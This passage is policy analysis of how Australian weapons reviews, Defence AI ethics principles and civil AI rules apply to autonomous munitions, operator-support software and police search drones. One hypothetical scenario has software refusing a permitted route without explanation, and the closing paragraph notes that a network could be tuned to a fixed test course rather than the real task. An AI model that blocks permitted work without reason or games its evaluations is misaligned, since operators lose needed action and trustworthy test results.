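According to the legal blog barnoldlaw's *Weapons* (2024), Colonel Damian Copeland chaired a 2024 expert meeting in Sydney on these reviews. He wants legal review to continue throughout a weapon's life. He also favours a "functional" approach, as the Lieber Institute article describes it. Reviewers would look at what each of a system's functions does and whether international law regulates it, rather than debate whether the system is a "weapon". Software that recommends targets to an analyst would then need a review even though it destroys nothing itself.

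Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, support broader reviews, which they consider "essential but insufficient". In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, they explain that AI can be opaque and may perform badly in unfamiliar conditions. Developers also keep changing it, and companies often hold the technical information that government reviewers need.

Reviewing the munition throughout its life would help with the updates, but someone would still have to decide which ones count as material modifications. A sensible rule would be to repeat the review after any change that could affect what the munition attacks, which includes a retrained network but not a new battery. In a war, though, the manufacturer might send a new version every week. A commander and a legal adviser in the field could review an ordinary weapon, but Buchan doubts that they would have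 the technical knowledge or expert help to review a complicated AI system. If the Army has already agreed on an update plan for the safety approval, it could add the legal tests to that plan.

The legal basis for continuing reviews is also disputed. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions obliges countries to "ensure respect" for the law of war. Goussac and Liivoja argue that this wording suits AI well because it isn't limited to new weapons or to the period before use. Buchan agrees that Article 1 requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but considers Article 36 broader in other ways because it applies from the first studies of a weapon and covers all international law that binds the country. The difference matters less for Australia, which is bound by both articles.

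A more basic objection is that reviewers can only apply existing law. As Goussac and Liivoja put it, a review is a procedure, so it can't settle how much human involvement the law should require or which uses of AI countries should forbid.

### What does "predictable" mean?

Much of the argument concerns predictability, because reviewers have to foresee what a weapon will do in normal use. Devitt and Copeland cite earlier work by Liivoja and others for the view that users must be reasonably confident about how an autonomous weapon will operate before they deploy it. This view leaves open exactly what users must be able to predict.

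The operator can't predict which vehicle the munition will attack, but if the limits work, it will attack only within the search area and during the next 20 minutes. If the tests were representative, the operator can expect about one attack in 2,400 in the desert to hit a civilian vehicle. Nobody can predict how the network will respond to a vehicle unlike any in its training data, such as a farmer's home-made tracked harvester.

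Requiring the first kind of prediction for every weapon would be unreasonable, because even an artillery crew can't predict exactly where each shell will land. But the crew knows roughly how the shells will scatter, and a tractor below doesn't change the pattern. Because the munition's errors depend on its surroundings, a low average error rate is not enough. The reviewer also needs to know how the errors vary, and the Army needs to use the munition only in conditions like those of the tests.

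### The case for a treaty

Campaigners want countries to agree on new limits instead of leaving each country to review its own weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, warns of unlawful killings, biased software and weaker accountability. The groups fear these weapons will become entrenched before countries regulate them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

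Under the ICRC's proposal, the munition would probably be restricted but not banned, because it targets vehicles. A broad definition of "unpredictable" could still ban it. For weapons that target people, a treaty would make the review much simpler, because the reviewer could reject a weapon for what it was designed to attack without having to judge whether its error rate was acceptable.

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to develop an "instrument" over the next two years, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief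 called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries had supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. A treaty would bind Australia if it joined and could affect which weapons Australian companies develop, although one objection is that it would do little if the countries most likely to use these weapons stayed out. Australia has joined treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions even though the United States and Russia have not, and both treaties are on Defence's list for weapons reviewers.

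### Australia's position

Australia has long preferred reviews to a ban. In *LAWS GGE 13-17 November 2017* (2017), the Australian Government called a sweeping prohibition "premature" but acknowledged the risks, including the spread of cheap autonomous weapons to armed groups. A year later, in *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, it argued that countries had no agreed definition of these weapons and that unpredictable systems had "no military utility". In 2019 it saw no need for a specific ban "at this time" if countries upheld existing law.

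However, Devitt and Copeland report that a Senate committee was not convinced in 2015 that existing law would be enough, and that it recommended the government support international efforts to regulate autonomous weapons.

The government has since moved some way in that direction. In 2025 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several other countries submitted draft articles that included prohibitions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. According to their title, the articles are based on existing humanitarian law, so they may mostly spell out what that law already forbids. The same year the Australian Government (2025) promised to do its "utmost" to help the UN expert group succeed. It does not appear to have said publicly whether it wants the new instrument to be binding.

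Australia has been more active on reviews themselves, hosting three annual expert workshops since 2023. At the third, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts described how their countries conduct reviews, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Sharing this information is useful because few countries are known to conduct reviews, but it doesn't replace agreement on what the law should allow.

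### Why civil regulators have no equivalent

CASA, AMSA and the road regulators try to prevent machines from injuring anyone, so they don't have to decide which people a machine may deliberately kill, whether killing them justifies the harm to others nearby, or when a person stops being a lawful target. A civil regulator could measure how often an autonomous munition hits a vehicle other than the one it selected, but couldn't use its own rules to decide whether the selected vehicle was a lawful target.

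Civil regulation could still offer some useful procedures. Article 36, a non-governmental organisation named after the provision, and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic drew lessons from other regulatory systems. They suggested publishing some results or processes, involving independent bodies in enforcement, and starting a new review when evidence of harm appears. Australia's AI policy allows for repeated reviews, but the lawyers who conduct them, unlike CASA's inspectors, work for the department that wants the weapon.

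As with the MQ-28 and Ghost Shark, some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who learned that the munition missed muddy vehicles would use mud as camouflage. But secrecy also keeps the public from telling a demanding review from a superficial one. The Australian Human Rights Commission had to infer from Defence's annual report and other documents that there "appears to be a willingness" to develop, test and use lethal autonomous weapons. SafeGround's *Australia Drags its Feet on Autonomous Weapons Regulation* reports that Andrew Leigh, a federal MP, called the country's approach "somewhat opaque".

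The Australian Department of Defence describes public trust as "critical" to the benefits of military AI. Devitt and Copeland cite a 2020 survey of more than 2,500 Australians, who had low trust in AI but trusted Defence and research institutions more than other organisations to use it.

Goussac and Liivoja argue that a country can build confidence by explaining when it reviews weapons and which standards it applies, without disclosing the outcome of any particular review. Australia submitted a paper on its review process to the UN in 2018. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, still lists the paper, but it predates the AI policy and the current capability gates. Defence could publish an updated description and report how many reviews it completes each year and how many lead to conditions or rejection. An enemy would learn almost nothing about individual weapons from those figures.

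## Can compliance with Australian ethical principles be tested?

Testers can check compliance with parts of Australia's ethical principles for AI, such as whether a system keeps usable records or makes more mistakes about some people than others. But neither the civil principles nor Defence's own say what result counts as a pass, and several depend on judgements about whose interests matter more. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, the most detailed Australian attempt to turn the ethics of military AI into project tasks, helps teams find problems but leaves most of those judgements to them.

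### Two lists of principles

In 2019 the Australian Government published *Australia's AI Ethics Principles*, eight voluntary principles for businesses and governments. In October 2025 it published simpler guidance for industry that builds on them, but the public service still uses the originals. The *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* relies on them, and the APS Academy's *AI Ethics Principles*, a training page for public servants, still listed them in July 2026.

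The Australian Department of Defence says its five principles align with the values of the 2019 framework, but in places they correspond only loosely.

| Civil principle (2019) | Closest Defence principle (2026) | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | Human-centric | A duty to consider effects on people replaces the aim of benefiting them; the environment drops out |
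| Human-centred values | Human-centric | Human rights move to the separate obligation to obey the law; diversity and personal autonomy drop out |
| Fairness | Bias and harm mitigation | Covers only unintended bias that staff could reasonably anticipate |
| Privacy protection and security | Reliable and secure | Security stays; privacy has no principle of its own |
| Reliability and safety | Reliable and secure | Reliability applies to well-defined uses |
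| Transparency and explainability | Explainable | Tracing inputs to outputs replaces telling people that AI affects them |
| Contestability | None | No process for challenging a decision |
| Accountability | Accountable | Responsibility rests with an identifiable Defence official |

Some of these changes make sense in war. A weapon can't benefit everyone it affects, and an army can't give an enemy crew a timely way to dispute a decision to attack them. The omissions are harder to justify elsewhere. If AI helps decide which sailors get promoted, the sailors could reasonably expect to know about it and to challenge the result. Defence's principles provide for neither, though privacy law and ordinary grievance procedures may still help them.

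### A Method for Ethical AI in Defence

In mid-2019, Defence's science organisation, the Air Force's innovation programme and the research centre Trusted Autonomous Systems held a three-day workshop in Canberra. It drew 104 people from 45 organisations, including the armed forces, universities, weapons companies and the Red Cross. They posted claims about what military AI should or should not do on a digital platform, added evidence for and against, and rated each other's contributions.

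Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, sorted the results into 20 topics under five "facets". Defence released the report in 2021, but it records the views of the workshop and is not official policy. Participants had noted that existing ethical principles could contradict each other, so the report offers questions instead of another list of principles:

- **Responsibility:** which people answer for what the system does?
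- **Governance:** what keeps it under control?
- **Trust:** what grounds do people have for relying on it?
- **Law:** does the planned use comply with the law?
- **Traceability:** which records show how it reached a decision?

Three tools go with the questions. The first is a checklist on which a team describes the military setting, the decisions the AI supports, how it works with its operators, and the ethical framework, experts and test methods the team will use. The second is a risk matrix with a row for each ethical issue, showing its risk rating, the planned actions, the deadline, the person responsible and progress. The third is a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP), which larger programs also need if their ethical risk exceeds a threshold. In it, the contractor explains how its software will meet Defence's legal and ethical requirements. The plan can contribute to an Article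 36 review.

The matrix makes it hard for a team to claim later that nobody had thought of a problem or been told to fix it, but it doesn't measure whether the problem still exists. In the report's example, a team finds unjust bias in an algorithm, rates the risk "high" and marks the work "50% complete". The rating concerns the risk to the project's objectives, not to the people the algorithm treats unfairly, and the suggested benefit of fixing the bias is greater support from stakeholders. A useful entry would also include the error rate for each group of people and the largest difference the team will accept.

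### One operator and 17 vehicles

Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, were the first to formally apply the method. They started from Allied IMPACT, a research system that Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States developed together. In a 2018 exercise, it let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles, a job that would normally take about 68 people.

The operator chooses a "play", such as searching an area, and the software proposes a vehicle and a route. Another program checks plans against operating policies, and a third takes the operator through nine steps before a weapon can be released. Gaetjens and colleagues imagined a version fit for real operations that would also monitor the operator's voice and eyes and take over tasks when the operator seemed overloaded.

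They wrote seven scenarios showing how such a system could cause ethical problems. Four of them give a fair idea of the range:

- **A bad guess.** A ground robot finds toys in a building, and the system classifies the people inside as probably children. Soldiers outside think they are fighters but aren't sure. The commander trusts the system and uses tear gas, and the occupants turn out to be fighters and cause casualties.
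- **An unexplained refusal.** The software blocks a quicker route through civil airspace even though air traffic control has no objection. The operator can't find out why, and the aircraft arrives too late.
- **A cyberattack.** The system fails while one person is managing 30 vehicles, which would normally need about 120 people. The operator hasn't practised manual control for months.
- **An unfair selection test.** Developers trained the voice monitor mostly on white men who were native English speakers. It misjudges the workload of other candidates, and Defence turns many of them away from the job.

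Based on this work, Gaetjens and colleagues thought Defence needed department-wide policy on when operators and commanders are responsible for decisions made by or with AI, training to match that responsibility, and standards for collecting and using data. They also advised developers that the fastest or most accurate algorithm may not be the best one if people can't understand its reasoning.

The method could not settle the hardest questions. One is how much an operator must know about a recommendation before it is fair to hold them responsible for approving it. Another is whether a tired operator's record should suffer if the software takes over some of their tasks and does them badly. The 2026 policy partly answers the first by requiring an Accountable Officer and adequate training, but it doesn't specify how much the operator must understand.

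One person did the work for the study in about eight weeks, nobody tested the scenarios, and there was no time for a thorough search of existing Defence policies. Kate Devitt also helped write both the method and the study. Even so, the study found that important terms lacked definitions, that teams had no tool for choosing which of the 20 topics mattered most, and that the method needed a topic on contestability. Two teams could therefore assess the same system and concentrate on quite different risks.

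### Athena AI

The second case concerns Athena AI, an Australian software product that identifies people and objects that soldiers must not attack, including civilians, people who are wounded or surrendering, and protected symbols such as the red cross. It alerts the operator, who makes the decision.

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), an article with the same main title as the workshop report, describes how the developers did this. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios involving difficult attacks. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also kept a risk matrix and checked it at every milestone. According to the article, the team can trace each neural network to its training data, settings and test results, which an outsider could check.

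The project also made "improved ethical decision making" a core measure of performance. The article gives no result for it because testing was still under way. It reports a stronger ethical culture, trust among the people involved and business growth for the company, but none of these shows that soldiers using the software make fewer wrongful attacks.

The authors also had ties to the project. Stephen Bornstein worked for the company, several others worked for the research centre that helped design the software's ethical and legal features, and two had written the workshop report. The method itself drew on some of the project's techniques. The case therefore shows that a company can follow the method, but it doesn't independently test whether the method works.

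### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

A later experiment came closer to measuring the effect on decisions. Ned Dobos and colleagues (the Australian Army Research Centre's *Australian Army Journal*, 2026) showed 12 film clips to each of 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The cadets acted as operators of a remote-controlled gun that protected friendly soldiers. An unknown person approached, and the cadet could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels that imitated Athena AI's and could be right or wrong, while others had no labels.

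The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether cadets made the correct decision. Wrong labels did not noticeably mislead them, and correct labels did not noticeably help. Having a human in control did not guarantee a correct decision. On the usual logistic assumption, the published coefficients imply that, in the sharper version of one set of clips, cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the person carried a rifle but only about 29 per cent when the person carried a camera.

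The cadets knew that labels could be wrong, so they may have decided to ignore them all. With 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The cadets could see the scene themselves, whereas an operator managing 17 vehicles can't watch every camera. If each vehicle sent one recommendation every five minutes, that operator would receive 204 an hour and have less than 18 seconds for each. Under that pressure, people may rely on the software much more.

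People also reject correct machine output. Devitt and colleagues discuss the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computer readouts showed a civilian signal, but several of the crew remembered identifying a fighter. A fair test of supervision has to count both the correct recommendations people reject and the wrong ones they accept.

Bode (2025) describes sufficient human control over the use of force as a recognised principle in several international initiatives. In *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, notes for a UN meeting in Geneva, Bode (2026) describes "human agency" as a neglected part of that control and links it to practical steps for deploying and using AI. In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that such principles now have to be put into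 practical terms. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Nadibaidze and Bode, 2026) has since provided a toolkit of best practices for policymakers, developers and users.

Agency roughly means being able to make a real choice. The Australian Army Research Centre's special issue on military AI asks whether operators can remain "something more than morally inert actioning devices", and notes that AI can affect which options people see and how quickly they have to choose. Testers could examine this by planting wrong recommendations in a realistic exercise. If operators caught all 30 of 30 independent errors, testers could be 95 per cent confident that operators miss no more than about one in ten under those conditions. They would have to repeat the exercise with more vehicles, because an operator who has enough time with five vehicles may not have enough with 17.

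Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth and Professor Hussein Abbass address the machine's side of the problem in *Digitising the Commander's Intent*, an article in the same special issue. Hepworth was directing the Army's office for coordinating robotic and autonomous systems in late 2025, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). A commander's intent is the purpose of an operation and the result the commander wants. Subordinates use it as a guide when their orders no longer fit the situation.

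Part of a commander's intent is easy to put into digital form. "Search the channel by dawn without endangering fishing boats" could become a deadline and a minimum distance from fishing boats, and testers could count how often the minehunting boat breaks either limit. But if a fishing boat began to sink nearby, a human crew would probably abandon the search to help, whereas the software would do so only if somebody had anticipated the emergency or trained it to respond to one. Passing the test would show that the boat stays within the written limits, but not that it serves the commander's purpose.

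### A pass-or-fail test for "explainable"

Defence's principle requires people to be able to trace how inputs relate to outputs, and requires the technology to "meaningfully accommodate" interaction with people. For the system that manages 17 vehicles, a test could have three parts:

1. **Records.** Assessors pick 300 past recommendations at random. Someone outside the development team must be able to find the inputs and software version for each and reproduce the output. If all 300 succeed, no more than about 1 per cent of the system's recommendations are likely to be untraceable.
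2. **Accuracy.** Testers change the factor named in an explanation. If the stated reason for refusing a route is civil airspace, they remove the airspace from the map. If the software still refuses the route, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.
3. **Usefulness.** Two groups of operators judge the same recommendations, some of them wrong, and only one group gets explanations. The system passes if that group rejects more of the wrong recommendations without also rejecting more of the right ones.

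The third part is necessary because, as Devitt and colleagues note, some explanations make people less sceptical. If operators rejected 60 of 100 wrong recommendations without explanations but only 45 with them, the system would fail even if its records were perfect.

Somebody still has to choose the pass marks and decide whom the explanations are for. An operator needs a short reason within seconds, while an accident investigator needs the full record and can spend weeks on it. Devitt and colleagues found no shared definition of a sufficient explanation and left it to the organisations that certify or buy the system to set the required level.

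The second part is also much harder for machine learning than for written rules because, as the Australian Army Research Centre's *Overcoming Challenges for Strategic Advantage* acknowledges, people can't easily explain a learned system's outputs. Testers can remove an airspace boundary from a map, but removing a truck from a photograph may also alter shadows and background that influenced the network.

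### A pass-or-fail test for "human-centric"

This principle requires Defence to consider the planned, likely and potential effects of AI on people "at all levels of involvement". Read literally, it is easy to test, because an assessor could ask for a dated record that lists everyone affected, the expected effects and the team's response. But a team could identify a serious harm, record it, do nothing and still pass.

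A stronger test would measure the effects. For the voice monitor, testers could compare how often it wrongly rates a normal workload as too high for native English speakers and for other candidates. Suppose it does so in 4 and 12 per cent of training sessions respectively, and Defence rejects any candidate with five or more "overload" ratings in 50 sessions. If the errors are independent, the monitor's mistakes would disqualify about 5 per cent of capable native speakers and about 73 per cent of other capable candidates. A team that tested the monitor but not the selection rule could miss how unfair the result would be, because the per-session figures look fairly close.

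Testers could therefore set a maximum difference between groups in the final selection results. They could not calculate the right maximum, or whether the monitor's benefit to tired operators justifies collecting data on their voices and eyes. They also cannot prove that the list of affected people is complete. In another scenario, an operator with an involuntary eye movement loses a promotion because the eye tracker records it as inattention. A team that had compared men with women and native speakers with others would not have found this problem.

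The same division runs through all five principles:

| Defence principle | What testers can measure | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable | Whether each decision has a named official | Whether that official knew enough to answer for it fairly |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Error rates for each group | How large a difference is acceptable |
| Explainable | Whether records are complete and explanations are accurate | Who needs an explanation, and how detailed it should be |
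| Human-centric | Workload, injuries and selection results | Whether the benefits to some people justify the burdens on others |
| Reliable and secure | Failure rates in stated conditions | Whether the stated use is narrow enough |

### What IEEE 7000 adds

IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the international engineering association IEEE, gives project teams a way to turn a value into something they can test. It comes from the same IEEE initiative as *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of principles that the organisers of the 2019 workshop used as a starting point for discussion.

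A team first describes how people will use the system and identifies who could be affected. It lists and ranks values with those people or their representatives. It then turns the values into requirements, designs the system to meet them and keeps records that others can inspect.

The case of the operator who could not find out why the software refused a route shows how this might work. The value is the operator's ability to make an informed choice. The ethical requirement could be that operators must know when a policy has restricted their options. The engineering requirement could then be that the screen must show the policy's name within two seconds of a refusal, which testers can easily check. If the display fails, the team can trace the failure through the records to the value it affects, much as engineers trace requirements to code in ordinary software.

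The standard covers this chain more systematically than the Defence method does, and a buyer could require it in a contract. But it prescribes a process without specifying values or an acceptable result, so two companies could both follow it and rank operator privacy and military effectiveness in opposite orders. The choice of whom to consult also matters a great deal for a weapon, because the civilians most at risk may live in another country and will probably never hear about the project.

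### Do the principles constrain anyone?

A serious objection to ethical principles is that they protect an organisation from criticism without restricting what it does. Assaad and Goussac's description of the 2026 policy as a statement of intent gives this objection some support. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), a study based on interviews with researchers and engineers at CSIRO, the national science agency, also starts from the premise that there is a gap between high-level principles and techniques developers can readily use.

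The voice monitor is a good test of the objection. Suppose the team finds and records the unfair results, a named official accepts the risk, and Defence then uses the monitor to select operators. The team has a responsible official, traceable records and evidence that it considered the effects on people. The bias principle requires a design that lets staff detect and correct bias, and the team could argue that it can always retrain the monitor. It could also claim the monitor is reliable by defining its use as measuring average workload. On a generous reading, the project complies with all five principles while treating people unfairly. Anti-discrimination law would probably be a stronger constraint, and in the scenario the rejected candidates sue.

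The best reply is that the principles are useful even if nobody can measure them, because they assign responsibility. An official who has to sign a statement that the monitor wrongly rejects most of the capable non-native speakers may well refuse, knowing that an inquiry could read it later.

But it depends on the official having enough information, time and authority to refuse. Gaetjens and colleagues cite M. C. Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. This could easily happen to an operator with 18 seconds per recommendation. A more senior official is better placed to refuse, but without an agreed limit on unfair rejections, an inquiry would struggle to show that the official had accepted too many.

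## What do civil AI rules ask of police and emergency services?

Civil AI rules require many government agencies to assess a use of AI, record it and name an official accountable for it. They do not set how often a search drone must find the person it is looking for, and the agency that wants the drone does most of the checking. Like other civil operators, police and fire services also need CASA's approval for many of their flights.

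### What the services operate

Australian police, fire and rescue services mostly use small drones that a pilot flies remotely. Police use them to look for missing people and photograph crash scenes, and fire crews use their thermal cameras to find the edge of a fire through smoke. Bomb squads drive ground robots by remote control. Fire and Rescue NSW has a tracked machine, the TAF20, that sprays water or foam while its operator stands up to 500 metres away.

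One well-documented program put Little Ripper drones on beaches in New South Wales (NSW). On 18 January 2018, somebody at Lennox Head saw two teenagers in trouble about 700 metres offshore, in a swell of about 3 metres. A lifeguard flew a drone out to them and dropped a pod that inflated in the water. This took about 70 seconds, whereas lifeguards might have needed six minutes to reach them. The boys held on to the pod and made their own way to shore.

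The University of Technology Sydney developed SharkSpotter, software to find sharks in the drones' video. Its developers say it is 90 per cent accurate, compared with 20 to 30 per cent for people watching aerial footage. The 90 per cent figure, like the munition maker's, combines missed sharks with false alarms.

Drone makers now sell docks from which a drone can take off, fly a planned route and return to recharge while its pilot is in another town. The Australian Federal Police's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* lists object recognition and "autonomous 3D mapping" as in limited operational use. The force doesn't describe either, so outsiders can't tell whether the mapping involves a drone.

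### Five sets of AI rules

| Rules | Who must do what | Binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI policy, version 2.0 | Federal agencies assess, register and review their uses of AI | Yes, but not on Defence | The agency, which reports high-risk uses |
| Federal technical standard (2025) | Agencies follow set criteria when they build or buy AI | Recommended | The agency |
| National assurance framework (2024) | Each government turns shared principles into its own rules | No | Each government |
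| NSW policy and assessment framework | State agencies register every use and assess it where required | Yes | The agency; a review committee advises on high risks |
| Police AI principles (2023) | Police forces keep people in charge of decisions | No | Each force |

The federal policy took effect on 15 December 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025) applies it to all "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", broadly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. It excludes the national intelligence community, including the intelligence work of the Australian Federal Police (AFP). The defence portfolio is also exempt, although Defence may adopt parts of the policy voluntarily (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026).

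Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, a use of AI is in scope if, among other things, its failure could cause "more than insignificant harm". A drone that searches for missing people would qualify. Early experiments are exempt only if they don't risk harming anyone, so a flight trial over volunteers would probably need an assessment.

For an in-scope use, the agency must complete an impact assessment and apply the agreed precautions before it deploys the system. It must also name an owner for that use and repeat the assessment after a material change. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* adds that agencies should watch for changes their suppliers make. High-risk uses need oversight by a board or senior executive and a review at least once a year. The agency reports a high-risk use to the Digital Transformation Agency only after deciding to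 deploy it, so the report gives outsiders no chance to object before that decision.

Much of this is only now starting, and agencies have until 15 December 2026 to begin assessing new uses and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing ones. The policy is still more specific than Defence's. Defence has no list of criteria for deciding which uses need an assessment and no fixed interval for reviews, and it could adopt both from this policy.

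The technical standard dates from 31 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Transformation Agency adopted technical standard for government’s use of Artificial Intelligence* says it covers AI from procurement to deployment, including AI embedded in other products. That wording would include a detector on a drone. But the policy says only that agencies "should" apply the standard.

State police and fire services are outside the federal policy. The national framework was meant to align the states and territories, and all of them agreed to it in June 2024. It covers governance, data, procurement, standards and a risk-based approach, but leaves each government to write its own requirements.

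### How New South Wales scores the risk

NSW already had mandatory rules, and its safeguards formed the basis of the national model, according to the NSW Government's *New AI framework upholds safe use of transformative technology*. In August 2026 the state replaced its AI ethics policy with an operational one. Agencies must register every use of AI, assess it if registration shows they need to, and refer high-risk and critical-risk uses to the AI Review Committee, according to Gliddon (2026) in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*. Fixed-rule automation that makes no predictions is exempt. A drone that flies a pre-programmed grid would therefore need no AI assessment unless someone added software to detect people.

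The policy isn't mandatory for councils, universities or outside suppliers. Councils employ many of the state's lifeguards, and Surf Life Saving is a charity, so a beach drone like the one at Lennox Head could be exempt from rules that apply to a police drone with the same software.

The assessment starts with 16 questions on matters such as the system's autonomy, the data it uses and the decisions it influences. Built-in scoring then sets the risk level. According to Digital NSW's *AI for public servants understanding new AI assessment framework*, the new version takes about 15 minutes, while the old one could take more than 40 hours and let agencies rate their own risk. Higher scores trigger a longer review. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for services, which would rate as high risk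 and need privacy, cyber security and legal reviews.

Fixed scoring makes it harder for an agency to rationalise a low rating, but the agency still supplies the answers. The committee advises on reducing the risk, a weaker function than CASA's power to refuse a flight.

In 2025 the NSW Auditor-General found 357 AI tools in use across 21 of the 26 agencies reviewed, according to Mondaq's *NSW Government Bulletin*. But fewer than half of the 21 largest departments and agencies had adopted a formal AI policy or worked AI into their existing rules, iTnews' *NSW auditor* reports.

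### The police principles

The Australia New Zealand Policing Advisory Agency, a joint body of the two countries' police forces, released nine AI principles in July 2023. The full text appears in AiPol's *Police Journal September 2025* (2025). The principles cover much the same topics as the 2019 ethics principles, but the one on human oversight is stricter. Under it, police should use AI only to inform decisions, not "to independently make decisions or determine outcomes".

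The principle is sensibly read as covering decisions about people, such as whom to arrest. Read literally, it would rule out any autonomous drone, because steering around a tree is also a decision. Search drones fall in between, because software that marks a square of forest as searched and moves the drone on helps determine where nobody will look for the rest of the afternoon.

Police forces choose how to apply the principles. The AFP has added AI assessments to its existing technology approvals and has a Responsible Technology Committee. Outside bodies, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman, can examine its classified material. Victoria Police's *AI Ethics Framework* combines the police principles with the 2019 ones and requires legal advice on every pilot or use, including advice on the state's human rights charter, which has no equivalent in NSW.

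A primer printed with the principles warns that an average accuracy figure can hide bias. If a face-recognition checkpoint is 99 per cent accurate and its errors are random, each error is a one-off nuisance. But if the software is biased against some feature of one person's face, that person gets stopped every time. The primer also points out that a human in the loop achieves nothing without the skill to question the output.

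### A drone that looks for a missing bushwalker

Suppose NSW Police want to search mountain forest with a 6-kilogram drone. The drone flies a grid by itself, out of the pilot's sight, and a neural network marks possible people in its thermal images. An officer looks at each mark and decides whether to send a ground team.

| Question | Approval or decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the flight safe? | CASA certificate and approval to fly beyond visual line of sight | Risk assessment, lost-link trials, a plan for keeping clear of rescue helicopters |
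| Is the use of images proper? | Police decision, with legal advice | Privacy assessment; rules on who sees the footage and when police delete it |
| Does it find people? | Police decision; no regulator sets a pass mark | Trials with volunteers in the same kind of forest |
| Who answers for it? | Entry in the state register, risk assessment and probably referral to the committee | Named owner, training records, a log of each mark and what the officer did about it |

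Section 27 of the New South Wales *Privacy and Personal Information Protection Act 1998* exempts police from the Act's privacy principles except in their administrative and educational work. The Rural Fire Service has no blanket exemption, so the same search footage could be subject to different rules depending on who flew the drone. Police should decide before a search what happens if the camera records something unrelated, such as a cannabis crop, because people may be less willing to report a missing friend if they think police will also use the search to look for crimes.

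The accuracy trials need the most care. Suppose the network finds 90 per cent of people in clearings but only 40 per cent of those under trees. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the walker is under trees, the overall detection rate is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55.

Before the flight, the search coordinator puts the chance that the walker is in this area at 80 per cent. The drone finds nothing. The chance that the walker is there anyway is now

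(0.8 × 0.45) ÷ (0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2) = 0.64.

A coordinator who had seen only the 90 per cent figure would calculate 29 per cent and might well move the ground teams elsewhere. Using the drone would then have made the search worse without breaching any of the five sets of rules.

A second flight would have many of the same blind spots, so testers should vary the angle and the time of day. They should also include a volunteer wrapped in a foil emergency blanket, which reflects the cold sky and can make a warm person look cold to the camera.

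False marks also take up the officer's time. If the drone takes 20,000 images and the network wrongly marks one in 100, usually because of a kangaroo or a warm rock, the officer has 200 false marks to check. At 30 seconds each, that takes 100 minutes. Raising the network's threshold would save time, but the network would miss more people.

Police may struggle to get the information they need to plan these trials. As AiPol notes, suppliers sometimes refuse to disclose training data, so police might never find out that a detector was trained on data from skiers in the Alps, for example.

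### The NIST tests for robots and drones

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has developed ready-made tests that emergency services can use on both the machine and its pilot. ASTM International, a standards body, has published many of the ground-robot test methods as formal standards. The apparatus is deliberately cheap so that any fire station can build a copy and compare its results with everyone else's.

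| Test | Apparatus | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | Sloping ramps, or wooden posts cut to different heights | Drive repeated laps with the operator out of sight of the robot | Laps completed without help, and the time taken |
| Eyesight | Charts of rings, each with a small gap | Report which way each gap faces | Smallest gap the operator can read through the camera |
| Search | A maze with an uneven floor and hidden targets | Explore it and identify the targets | Targets found, and the time taken |
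| Drone handling | Stands holding buckets at different angles, with a ring inside each | Position the drone so that its camera sees a whole ring | Correct photographs within a time limit |

In the bucket test, the ring appears complete only if the drone is in the right place and pointing the right way, so a photograph is enough to score the test. A service can test several pilots with one drone, or one pilot with several drones, but it has to choose its own pass mark.

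These tests would suit Defence for operator-controlled equipment, such as the Army's bomb-disposal robots. Soldiers could run them in gloves, at night or with a weak radio signal, and Defence could compare the results directly with those of police bomb squads. Small samples need careful interpretation, because a robot that completes ten laps without a failure could still fail about one lap in four, at 95 per cent confidence.

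The tests are much less informative about autonomy. The bucket test would show that the police pilot can hold the drone steady above a clearing, but not that the network recognises a person there. Developers could also train a network on the course, since it is fixed and published, and the network could become very good at finding white buckets without getting better at finding people.

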